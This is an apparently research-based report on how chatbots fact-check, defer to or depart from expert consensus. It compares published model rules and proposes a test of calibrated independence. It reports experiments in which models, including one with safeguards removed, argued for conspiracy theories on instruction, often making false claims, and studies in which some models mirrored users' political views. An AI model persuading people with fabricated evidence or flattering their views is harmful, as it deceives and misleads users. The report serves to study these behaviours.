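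Wack and Warren collected requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and looked at 19,042 posts that Grok had called true or false. Grok called 51.4% of them true, although a user had doubted, or pretended to doubt, each one. Wack and Warren then had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

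If we take Perplexity's judgements as correct and weight them by how often Grok gave each verdict, Grok accepted about 82% of the accurate posts and 17% of the inaccurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a threshold, c, of almost zero, so by this measure Grok was neither especially credulous nor especially doubtful. The calculation leaves out posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict, and Grok and Perplexity may make some of the same errors.

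Grok did worse during breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes incorrect fact-checks from the first days of that war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok still missed some manipulated material during the Middle East conflict of 2026, but at other times it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises readers not to rely on a single Grok verdict about a fast-moving story, while accepting that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall.

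Grok's reputation affects how people respond to its answers. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in *@Grok Is This True?*, fact-checks by chatbots changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but Perplexity's verdicts produced no such split.

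### Why an audit cannot isolate an instruction

Claude scored 59 points higher than Grok in ADL's index, but the two products differ in their training data, safety training, search tools and system prompts. Any of these could explain the gap, and ADL's test could not separate their effects. Comparisons over time have the same problem. For example, both refusals and web access changed between NewsGuard's audits.

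Search alone can make chatbots seem to have different attitudes to the media. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* analysed the links in 12,600 answers from six chatbots. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC forbids AI companies to collect its pages without permission, and some comply. This is a more likely reason for the gap than xAI having told Grok to trust the British press.

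In the 100-post study, the versions of Grok available through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The public bot may have done worse because of its instructions, its search results or the surrounding thread. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a tester would have to change one line of the prompt and keep the model, the search results and the questions the same. Among the audits, the comparison with Fun Mode comes closest to this.

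### Persuading people for and against

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots change people's belief in conspiracy theories. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. Participants then discussed the theory with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

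The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, they told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. The instructions explicitly allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Tried to argue for the theory | False claims when told to argue for |
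|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | – | 21% | 3.6% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o changed people's beliefs as much when it argued for a conspiracy theory as when it argued against one. The model's normal safeguards made almost no difference. In the first experiment, people the model persuaded of one theory also came to believe somewhat more in others they had not discussed.

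GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly refused when the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined outright in another 15.6%. It made some attempt to promote the theory in about a fifth of them, but on average participants believed the theory less afterward than before.

Ordering a model to argue for a theory is very different from telling it to be sceptical or to distrust the media, so these results are not evidence of spillover. They do show that a good audit ranking does not guarantee that a model will resist a bad system prompt. An earlier Claude model ranked first in ADL's index, but Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories on request as readily as GPT-4o did.

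The harm was reversible, at least in the short term. After the first experiment, another GPT-4o conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, the share of participants willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a conversation against it. That share rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, and neither rise was statistically significant.

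### Telling the model to be accurate

The accuracy instruction cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, and barely changed its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and people's belief in it fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was about two thirds as persuasive as without the instruction.

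This bears on xAI's condition that politically incorrect claims be "well substantiated". GPT-4o could evidently tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow a similar condition, at least in part. But such a condition applies to individual claims, so GPT-4o could meet it and still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations under the accuracy instruction, belief in the conspiracy theory rose by about 5 points.

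The benefit may be smaller in ordinary chatbots. The researchers added the demand for accuracy and removed the permission to invent evidence at the same time, so a developer whose prompt never gave that permission would probably gain less. The researchers preregistered the other three experiments but not this one, and they label its results exploratory.

### Theories about unfolding events

A model may have hardly any facts to cite against a conspiracy theory about an assassination that happened days ago, whereas it can draw on decades of rebuttals to the claim that the moon landing was faked. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model could still reduce belief in theories about such recent events. They recruited 472 people within 11 days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024, and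 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them held a conspiratorial view of the event. Some discussed it with a model that tried to talk them out of it, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to the model about something else.

The conversations lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's murder, compared with the unrelated conversations. In each case, they also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. The effects are smaller than in the experiments with older theories, although those experiments had no comparison group and used people who were unsure.

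In the Trump conversations, the model relied less on evidence and argument than it had in earlier debates about classic theories. It spent more of its replies stressing how little anyone knew, asking open questions and recommending credible sources. More information about the killer was available by the time of the Kirk experiment, and the model again relied mostly on facts.

It is unclear whether the conversations made people more resistant to the next rumour. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had the debunking conversation in the first experiment were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. After a mass shooting at a Michigan church in September 2025, people who had the conversation in the Kirk experiment were no less likely than the comparison groups to hold conspiratorial views about it, though they scored slightly lower on general belief in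 conspiracies.

After the Trump shooting, the conversations reduced belief in a rumour but did not detectably increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there was no clear one yet. After Kirk's murder, when officials had more to report, the conversations raised trust by 5.1 points compared with the unrelated conversations.

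## How companies and governments word the demand for independence

The audits could not isolate the effect of any one instruction, and testing an instruction requires its exact wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all published rules or prompts about when their models should disagree, and the US government has set requirements for the models it buys. All of these texts call for truthfulness, but they differ in whom the model may contradict and how much evidence they require. OpenAI and Anthropic limit balanced treatment to questions that are still open.

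### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long public document on how the company wants its models to behave, with sample answers marked as compliant or as violations. OpenAI has revised it since the October 27, 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers, and one on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the *Model Spec* a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it.

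The October 2025 version has separate rules for users and for consensus. Under the rule for users, the facts in an answer should not depend on how someone phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". In one sample, a user asks about a definition of the US electoral college and calls the definition "kind of bad". The compliant answer describes the definition as accurate and short, then suggests what a fuller one could include. OpenAI marks two other answers as violations. One sides with the user and offers only vague criticism. The other contradicts the user but praises the definition uncritically, calling it great and proposing no changes, so OpenAI evidently does not want the model to simply oppose the user.

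For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, OpenAI wants the model to use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with "the strongest scientific support". When there are several significant views, it should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but a new finding can have strong evidence and little acceptance, and the rule does not specify which should then count for more.

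OpenAI also forbids "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. The model may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user. So ChatGPT should not start a persuasive debunking conversation, like those in Costello and colleagues' experiments, unless the user asks for one.

These rules are defaults, and businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override many of them. In one compliant sample, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without disclosing the instruction to the user. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, and pledges in *Our approach to the Model Spec* not to use system messages there to compromise objectivity. An instruction to presume that the media are biased would be hard to reconcile with that pledge.

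### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it can influence Claude's weights as well as guide the people who write Claude's prompts.

The constitution, published in January 2026, says that Claude's confidence in a claim should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of a scientific or government body. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty and avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. The requirement also limits dissent. For example, Claude may mention weak evidence against a health agency's position but should not present it as decisive.

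This differs from telling a model to presume that a class of sources is biased. Claude can still treat an agency's statement as strong evidence, and needs a reason specific to the case to give it less weight. On political subjects, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information, to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and not to volunteer opinions. It does not ask for balance on settled factual questions, such as whether the Earth is round.

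### The published Grok prompts

Grok's current instructions are harder to establish. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, but as of September 2026 it had last updated them on November 18, 2025. It has since released newer models, including Grok 4.5 in July 2026, which Musk called "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The published prompts may therefore no longer apply. Willison wrote in 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its user-facing chatbots.

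*Grok 4.1*, a page in a third-party collection of prompts, reproduces instructions for a later model. They closely resemble the lines xAI added on July 6, 2025. Both versions tell the model to seek sources from all parties and to assume that the media are biased, and both set the same condition on politically incorrect claims.

*GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a copy of an earlier prompt, includes suspicion of X users and a demand for empirical evidence, two safeguards missing from this passage. If the later copy is accurate, xAI went back to telling the model to distrust newspapers without also telling it to distrust anonymous posts. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed that this combination is the most likely to raise a model's confidence in a fringe claim.

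The request for sources from all parties does not solve this problem. It covers who appears in the search results, but not how much attention each view deserves, which OpenAI's rule addresses. If a party has no evidence, a model that gives every party equal space will make that party's case look stronger than it is.

The July 13 prompt also let Grok ignore a user's demand for a certain format or a partisan response to a subjective political question. This is sensible when a user asks Grok to say in one word which side it supports in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. OpenAI, however, gives an example in which the user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war and allows only "Yes" or "No". OpenAI counts "Yes" as compliant and a long discussion of the question's complexity as a violation. Refusing to answer in one word avoids misleading people when a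 question is open, but it is evasive when the answer is clear.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok praised Hitler, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of dogmas such as DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

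These principles don't require a model to distrust the press or the scientific consensus. But the order names only one ideology as an example of dogma, and its examples of biased output all lean in the same political direction. In one, a model would not misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, the same dilemma as in OpenAI's sample. A company that wants federal contracts might respond by making its models more accurate, or by softening true statements about discrimination that an official could take for ideology. The first principle forbids such softening, but someone still has to decide which statements are facts.

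The order binds federal agencies and applies to AI companies through their contracts with those agencies. It doesn't regulate what chatbots tell the public, and a later president could revoke it because it is not a statute. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending and procurement, told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain documents such as a vendor's acceptable use policy and its description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that violate the principles. The guidance relies mainly on this documentation rather than a common test of accuracy.

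The table compares the four texts. The row for Grok covers only the lines on controversial questions.

| Text | Whom the model may contradict | Evidence required | Consensus and expertise | Weak and strong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users | Reliable sources and scientific support | Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | No false neutrality |
| Askell and colleagues | Users and official bodies | Evidence and sound reasoning, with confidence to match | Evidence can outweigh an official position | Several perspectives only where consensus is lacking |
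| *Grok 4.1* | The media and prevailing political norms | "Well substantiated", for politically incorrect claims | Sources for all parties, with the media presumed biased | No rule against treating them as equal |
| US order | Not specified | Truthfulness, historical accuracy and scientific inquiry | Uncertainty where reliable information conflicts | No explicit rule |

### The case for departing from consensus

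Official bodies are sometimes confidently wrong. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. Specialists in aerosols (tiny airborne droplets) disputed this, and the organisation later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A model that always deferred to the organisation would have repeated the mistake to people deciding whether to open a window. The problem is worse for a model without web access, which may keep repeating an official position after the institution has abandoned it.

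A second argument is that a model's own sense of what is mainstream may be slanted. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. If developers tell such a model to follow mainstream opinion, it may follow the opinion of one political camp. But the measured slant depends heavily on the test. Timoneda also cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A developer who pushed a model to the right to correct its questionnaire results could therefore introduce a slant into answers that had none.

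Caution can also hide facts. In one of OpenAI's samples, a user asks for average scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test, by ethnicity and parental education. Refusing is a violation, while the compliant answer gives the published figures and adds that socioeconomic status and access to good schools influence them. In another sample, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and it is also a violation to describe its monuments and public gatherings but leave out the 1989 massacre. OpenAI argues that declining to discuss a divisive subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

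Such evasion occurs in practice and can depend on the user's language. Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but 19% when asked in English.

These are good reasons to let models contradict official bodies and state unwelcome facts, but weaker reasons to discount a whole class of sources. Researchers who doubted the World Health Organization had evidence about how droplets travel, and the test scores come from the organisation that runs the test. In both cases, a model would get the right answer by giving more weight to good evidence, including evidence from institutions.

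### Whether the model can judge the evidence

A condition such as "well substantiated" protects users only if the model can tell which claims meet it. Even a model that judges claims fairly well will make many mistakes if the consensus is usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that official positions are wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and that a model detects 80% of these errors but also rejects 5% of the 980 correct positions. It departs from the official position 65 times and is right to do so only 16 times. It gives 53 wrong answers, 49 from unjustified departures and 4 from errors it missed, compared with 20 if it had always deferred.

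In general, let e be the share of official positions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the model detects, and f the share of correct positions that it wrongly rejects. Departing from the official position reduces the total number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

With the numbers above, f would have to fall below about 1.6%. But if official positions were wrong 20% of the time, the same model would make 80 errors by using its own judgement and 200 by deferring. The case for independence is therefore much stronger where institutions often err, perhaps including the first days of a crisis, than on questions researchers have studied for decades. An instruction that applies equally to all subjects does not reflect this difference.

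The calculation treats every departure as a flat contradiction, but a model has milder options. In March 2020, it could have reported the World Health Organization's position, added that aerosol scientists disputed it, and explained why. That answer would have been useful whichever side proved right. Anthropic's requirement that confidence match the evidence encourages such answers more directly than permission to make politically incorrect claims does.

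A model can also merely claim to meet the condition, as Grok did in its July 2025 answer about political violence. Such conditions can still have some effect, since Costello and colleagues' accuracy instruction did restrain GPT-4o. A stricter condition would require the model to identify the study or document it relies on, so that the user could check it, which is impossible when the model only mentions "data and analysis". xAI's abandoned wording about empirical evidence came somewhat closer to such a requirement.

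### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

OpenAI's test of political bias uses about 500 prompts written with five slants, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model grades the answers for faults such as expressing a personal political opinion, covering only one side, or declining to engage without good reason. It also checks whether an answer dismisses the user's viewpoint or amplifies the user's political language. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

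This test partly measures sycophancy, as *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an article about the test, argues. The article notes that OpenAI itself acknowledges that people rating a model's output during training tend to prefer answers that match their politics. A model that learns from those ratings can end up echoing both liberals and conservatives without leaning towards either side on average.

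Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model pairs of prompts that ask for help with opposing positions on the same subject. A grading model judges whether the two answers engage equally well with their requests. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments. The results published in November 2025 cover 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model as the main grader, so the small differences among the top four mean little.

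Both companies use single questions and vary the slant of the request, but a real user may reveal a political identity over several messages. Timoneda tested this situation in 7,500 multi-message conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Scripted users, identical except for their randomly assigned politics, mentioned their views in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza.

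Every system accommodated the user on pizza, but they differed on abortion. OpenAI's GPT took a position that mirrored the views of every kind of user. This conflicts with two Model Spec defaults, taking no stance on most moral questions and not changing a stance to please the user. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not move towards their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Its accommodation also extended to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

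An average score can hide such differences. Timoneda also found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The study doesn't show whether xAI's prompts, its training or something else caused the change.

### Why even-handedness does not show accuracy

A test of even-handedness does not check which side is correct. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for two essays on abortion, because informed people disagree about the values involved. If the essays were about whether vaccines cause autism, a model that argued both sides equally well would get full marks, even though one of the essays would mislead its readers. A model that refused to endorse the false side would lose marks.

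Grok did slightly better than the Claude models on Anthropic's test of political even-handedness but came last in the Anti-Defamation League's index. A model can help Democrats and Republicans equally well and still help someone promote an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

The opposite combination also occurs. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT mirrored users' views on abortion but held firm on climate change and Nazism whatever the user's politics. Five of the six systems held firm on those two subjects, while Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. Both subjects are among the best documented, so a model has plenty of rebuttals to draw on. Its firmness on them is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an obscure theory or a day-old rumour.

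## How calibrated independence could be defined and tested

A test of both accuracy and even-handedness needs a standard for when a model should disagree with experts. Philosophers have long debated when ordinary people should do so, and testers could draw on their arguments for conditions to measure in a model.

### What expert agreement is worth

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice usually can't check their claims directly, because only other experts can assess most of them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might still use: how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before.

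An instruction to assume that the media are biased uses only one of the five. Bias does matter. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But evidence of bias can settle whom to trust only if it applies to one side and the novice has no other evidence. Someone who discounts newspapers because of their interests should also ask what an anonymous account on X gains from its posts.

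Goldman thinks track records may be the best guide, because novices can often check a prediction afterwards even if they could never have made it. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens.

The value of agreement depends on how the experts came to agree. Suppose experts X and Y both believe a claim H. By Bayes' rule,

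final odds of H = prior odds × [P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)].

The last ratio is how much Y's agreement adds. If Y believes whatever X believes, like the follower of a guru, both probabilities in the ratio are 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

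As an invented example, suppose X believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim has a 50% probability of being true, learning that X believes it raises that to 80%. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, learning that Y agrees raises the probability to 94%. If Y only copies X, the probability stays at 80%. If Y partly follows X, agreeing with 90% of the true claims X believes and 60% of the false ones, Y's agreement raises the probability to 86%.

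Experts can be partly independent because they gather their own evidence or look for objections to a colleague's reasons before accepting them. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions.

In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén applies this reasoning to the 97% of climate scientists who agree that human activity is warming the planet. If a few powerful scientists had persuaded all the others on their word alone, the agreement would support the claim no more strongly than the opinion of those few. It provides much stronger support because climate scientists largely assess the claim for themselves, often from different evidence. Dellsén concludes that experts should make up their own minds so that everyone else can rely on the result.

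Dellsén also argues that disagreement is a poor measure of independent thought. If half a community copies one member and the other half copies a rival, the community is as divided as it can be, but only those two members are thinking for themselves. By the same logic, a model that always rejected the official answer would depend on it just as much as a model that always accepted it.

### Whether non-experts should do their own research

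Levy (2022), in *Do your own research!*, argues that people without expertise usually do worse by examining the evidence themselves than by accepting an expert consensus. They go wrong because judging the evidence takes expertise so specific that even a cognitive neuroscientist may be unable to assess a claim in developmental neuroscience. Laziness is not the problem. Levy cites research on online groups that opposed masks during the pandemic, some of which held tutorials on analysing county infection figures.

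Levy recommends "shallow" research, which means finding out whom to believe by consulting reliable sources written for non-experts. This works only for someone who trusts mainstream sources to be broadly accurate. An instruction to distrust the media would therefore deprive a chatbot of one of its main ways to find out what experts think.

Levy argues that people who look further into a subject should do so to understand it, and should expect to meet convincing arguments they can't answer. When a pupil's experiment contradicts Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to how far it stretches, the pupil is right to conclude that the experiment went wrong. Levy accepts that enough failures of different kinds can count against an official account, but gives no formula for how many. A model would need varied attempts too, because asking the same model ten times may repeat the same error,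 just as repeating the experiment with the same faulty spring would.

Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, summarises the philosopher Jonathan Matheson's view that independent inquiry helps people understand a claim and deal with later objections, even if asking an expert is the better way to get the answer. Winokur adds that a novice who investigates well can teach others general skills, such as asking whether a claim has any evidence or knowing when to double-check an answer. This works only if the subject is easy enough for the novice to make real progress.

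These replies are reasons for a chatbot to explain the evidence and the objections to it, but they don't show that it should give its own conclusion more weight than the experts'. The case for departing from the experts is stronger when their agreement is unreliable. Levy's examples include the apparent consensus before the Iraq war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and expert communities that exclude people with relevant knowledge, such as indigenous people who know the medicinal value of local plants.

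In *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic*, Levy and Savulescu (2020) argue that non-experts should defer to the consensus on climate science and vaccines because many different kinds of people have tested it many times. They argue that the response to COVID-19 in May 2020 differed because it required expertise from many fields, and a consensus worth deferring to had not yet formed.

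A language model may perform as well as experts in one field and no better than a novice in another, so how far it should rely on its own judgement depends on its record in that field. Its mistakes also reach more people than a single expert's do. If a thousand people get the same wrong answer from one chatbot, comparing their answers will not reveal the error, because the answers all come from the same source.

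### Four conditions a model can fail

Four conditions define calibrated independence in terms a tester can measure, and a model can fail any of them while meeting the others.

A model's confidence should match its accuracy, both when it agrees with the consensus and when it departs from it. Pooling the two cases can hide a serious fault. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 90% confidence. It agrees with the consensus on 900 of them and gets 864 right, and it departs from the consensus on the other 100 and gets 36 right. It is right on 900 questions overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is slightly underconfident when it agrees with the consensus, where its accuracy is 96%, and badly overconfident when it departs from it, where its accuracy is only 36%.

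A model's answers should also change with evidence and not with pressure. Ma and colleagues measured these two kinds of change with separate rates, but their results on common misconceptions are hard to interpret. After reading a reference note, the four models corrected only 7% to 17% of their mistakes about misconceptions, compared with 59% to 90% on the other three sets of questions. The models may have been more likely to repeat popular errors despite the evidence, or the notes may have been less useful. The researchers had to build the notes on misconceptions from Wikipedia pages, whereas the other datasets supplied a relevant passage or a worked solution. A tester should therefore check that a note answers the question before blaming a model for ignoring it.

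The model should judge mainstream and fringe sources by the same standard, which does not mean giving them equal weight. A tester could invent an outlet, state that it was right in 90 of its last 100 reports on a subject, and call it a national newspaper in half the trials and an independent blog in the rest. The model's confidence should depend on the record. If the model is much less confident just because the outlet is called a newspaper, or just because it is called a blog, it is applying a double standard.

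Finally, an instruction about tone should leave factual answers unchanged. A model told to be blunt or funny may ridicule the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but it should call the claim false as confidently as it would without the instruction. Grok's Fun Mode seems not to have met this condition.

### A worked example

Suppose experts have answered 100 yes-or-no questions and are right on 95 of them. A tester asks a model how likely each of the experts' answers is to be correct. One simple measure is

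gap = average confidence in the experts' answers − share of those answers that are right.

A model that gives the experts' answers 70% confidence on average has a gap of −25 points, which means it is too contrarian. One that always gives 100% has a gap of +5 points, which means it is too deferential. A model that always gives 95% would have no gap, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the experts' five mistakes.

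The Brier score is more informative. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence that the experts were right and the outcome (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong), so lower scores are better.

| Confidence in the experts' answers | Gap | Expert errors the model singles out | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | −25 | None | 0.110 |
| 100% on every question | +5 | None | 0.050 |
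| 95% on every question | 0 | None | 0.048 |
| 0% on five correct answers, 100% on the rest | 0 | None | 0.100 |
| 60% on ten answers, including four errors; 99% on the rest | 0 | Four, with six false alarms | 0.034 |
| 0% on the five errors, 100% on the rest | 0 | All five | 0 |

The last four models have the same gap but differ greatly in their value to a user. The one that rejects five correct answers is confidently wrong on ten questions, and its score is twice as bad as the score of the model that always defers. The model with 60% confidence in ten answers never contradicts the experts, since it still rates each of their answers as more likely right than wrong. It is useful because it shows people where to be careful, and it does better than complete deference.

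A gap of −25 points could reflect either contrarianism or general underconfidence, because an underconfident model might give 70% to every claim it judges true. To distinguish the two, the tester should also ask the model about matters with no official position, such as the result of a calculation. A generally underconfident model will give probabilities that are too low there as well, while a contrarian one will do so mainly for what experts say.

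Cacioli points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated on average without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Measures of that ability, called discrimination, can also conflict, so a tester should report more than one. On trivia questions, Cacioli's version of Llama-3 was better calibrated than Mistral by the standard measure. Mistral scored higher on one measure of discrimination, a variant of d′ (1.97 to 1.39), but lower on another, the AUC (0.71 to 0.77).

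### The proposed test

Testing whether instructions cause overshoot requires both true and false claims, including some of each that experts accept and some that they reject. In the table, "heterodox" describes a claim that contradicts the consensus at the time, regardless of the evidence for it.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Astronauts landed on the moon | COVID-19 does not spread through the air (the official position in March 2020) |
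| Heterodox | The US National Security Agency collects Americans' data on a large scale (before officials confirmed it) | NASA faked the moon landings |

The test needs the true heterodox claims because, without them, a model that rejected every heterodox claim would get a perfect score, and any model that became more open to such claims would seem to have got worse.

The tester would put every claim to the same model under five system prompts:

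- no instruction
- an instruction to think independently
- an instruction to distrust the media
- an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims
- neutral text of the same length, for example about how to format dates

The neutral text serves as a control because adding any text can change a model's answers. In Kanaan and colleagues' study, unrelated text changed credibility ratings, but it changed the share of false notices that models acted on by no more than 4 percentage points. A control that looks unnecessary on one measure may therefore matter on another.

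In the main runs, the user expresses no opinion. In further runs, the user states a view for or against the claim, to show whether the model mirrors it. The model should answer an open question before choosing between "true", "false" and "not established", because asking for a rating first can change what a model does next. Search results should be the same in every condition.

The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose an instruction raises a model's acceptance of false heterodox claims from 5% to 10%. If each condition used different claims, a tester would need about 430 claims per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same claims in both conditions should reduce that number. Asking about one claim 430 times would show only how the model treats that claim.

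A test with equal numbers of all four kinds of claim is good for measuring discrimination but gives a misleading picture of calibration. The experts are wrong half the time in this test, so a model that sensibly expects them to be right 95% of the time would look far too deferential. The tester should therefore measure calibration on a separate set of questions, sampled without regard to whether the experts turned out to be right.

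### Which results would favour which explanation

The tester can then calculate d′ and c separately for mainstream and heterodox claims and compare the values under each instruction with those under the neutral text. A rise in c means the model has become stricter about that kind of claim.

| Explanation | c for mainstream claims | c for heterodox claims | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Rises | Rises | d′ stays the same |
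| Distrust of one kind of source | Rises | Falls | Mainly under the media instruction, on claims where news reports supply the evidence |
| Persona inference | Rises for claims the character would reject | Falls for claims the character would like | Spreads to topics the instruction never mentions |
| Mirroring the user | Follows the user's view | Follows the user's view | Also happens with no instruction |
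| Better judgement | Little change | Little change | d′ rises for both kinds |

Persona inference and distrust of the source predict similar changes in c, so telling them apart depends on which heterodox claims are tested. A conspiratorial character should readily accept that a spy agency is watching everyone, but has no reason to accept a technical claim about how far droplets travel. If an instruction makes a model accept the first kind of claim and not the second, regardless of the evidence, persona inference is the better explanation. If the model accepts both kinds more often, but only when a newspaper supplies the opposing evidence, distrust of the source is more likely.

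Ma and colleagues, Kanaan and colleagues, Gupta and Tanwisuth, and Liu and colleagues each covered part of this design. None of them set out to test claims that the experts got wrong, so their results can't show whether a model departs from a consensus when it should.

### Who decides which claims are true

The people who label the claims may share the bias under study. A panel that trusts official bodies too much will label a true heterodox claim false, and the test will penalize a model that correctly accepts it. Even careful labellers disagree. When Kanaan and colleagues' two annotators sorted the same 60 items into four categories, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed only about whether an item was true or unverifiable, and agreed completely on which items were problematic. A test that treats "unverifiable" as false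 would count this uncertainty as model error.

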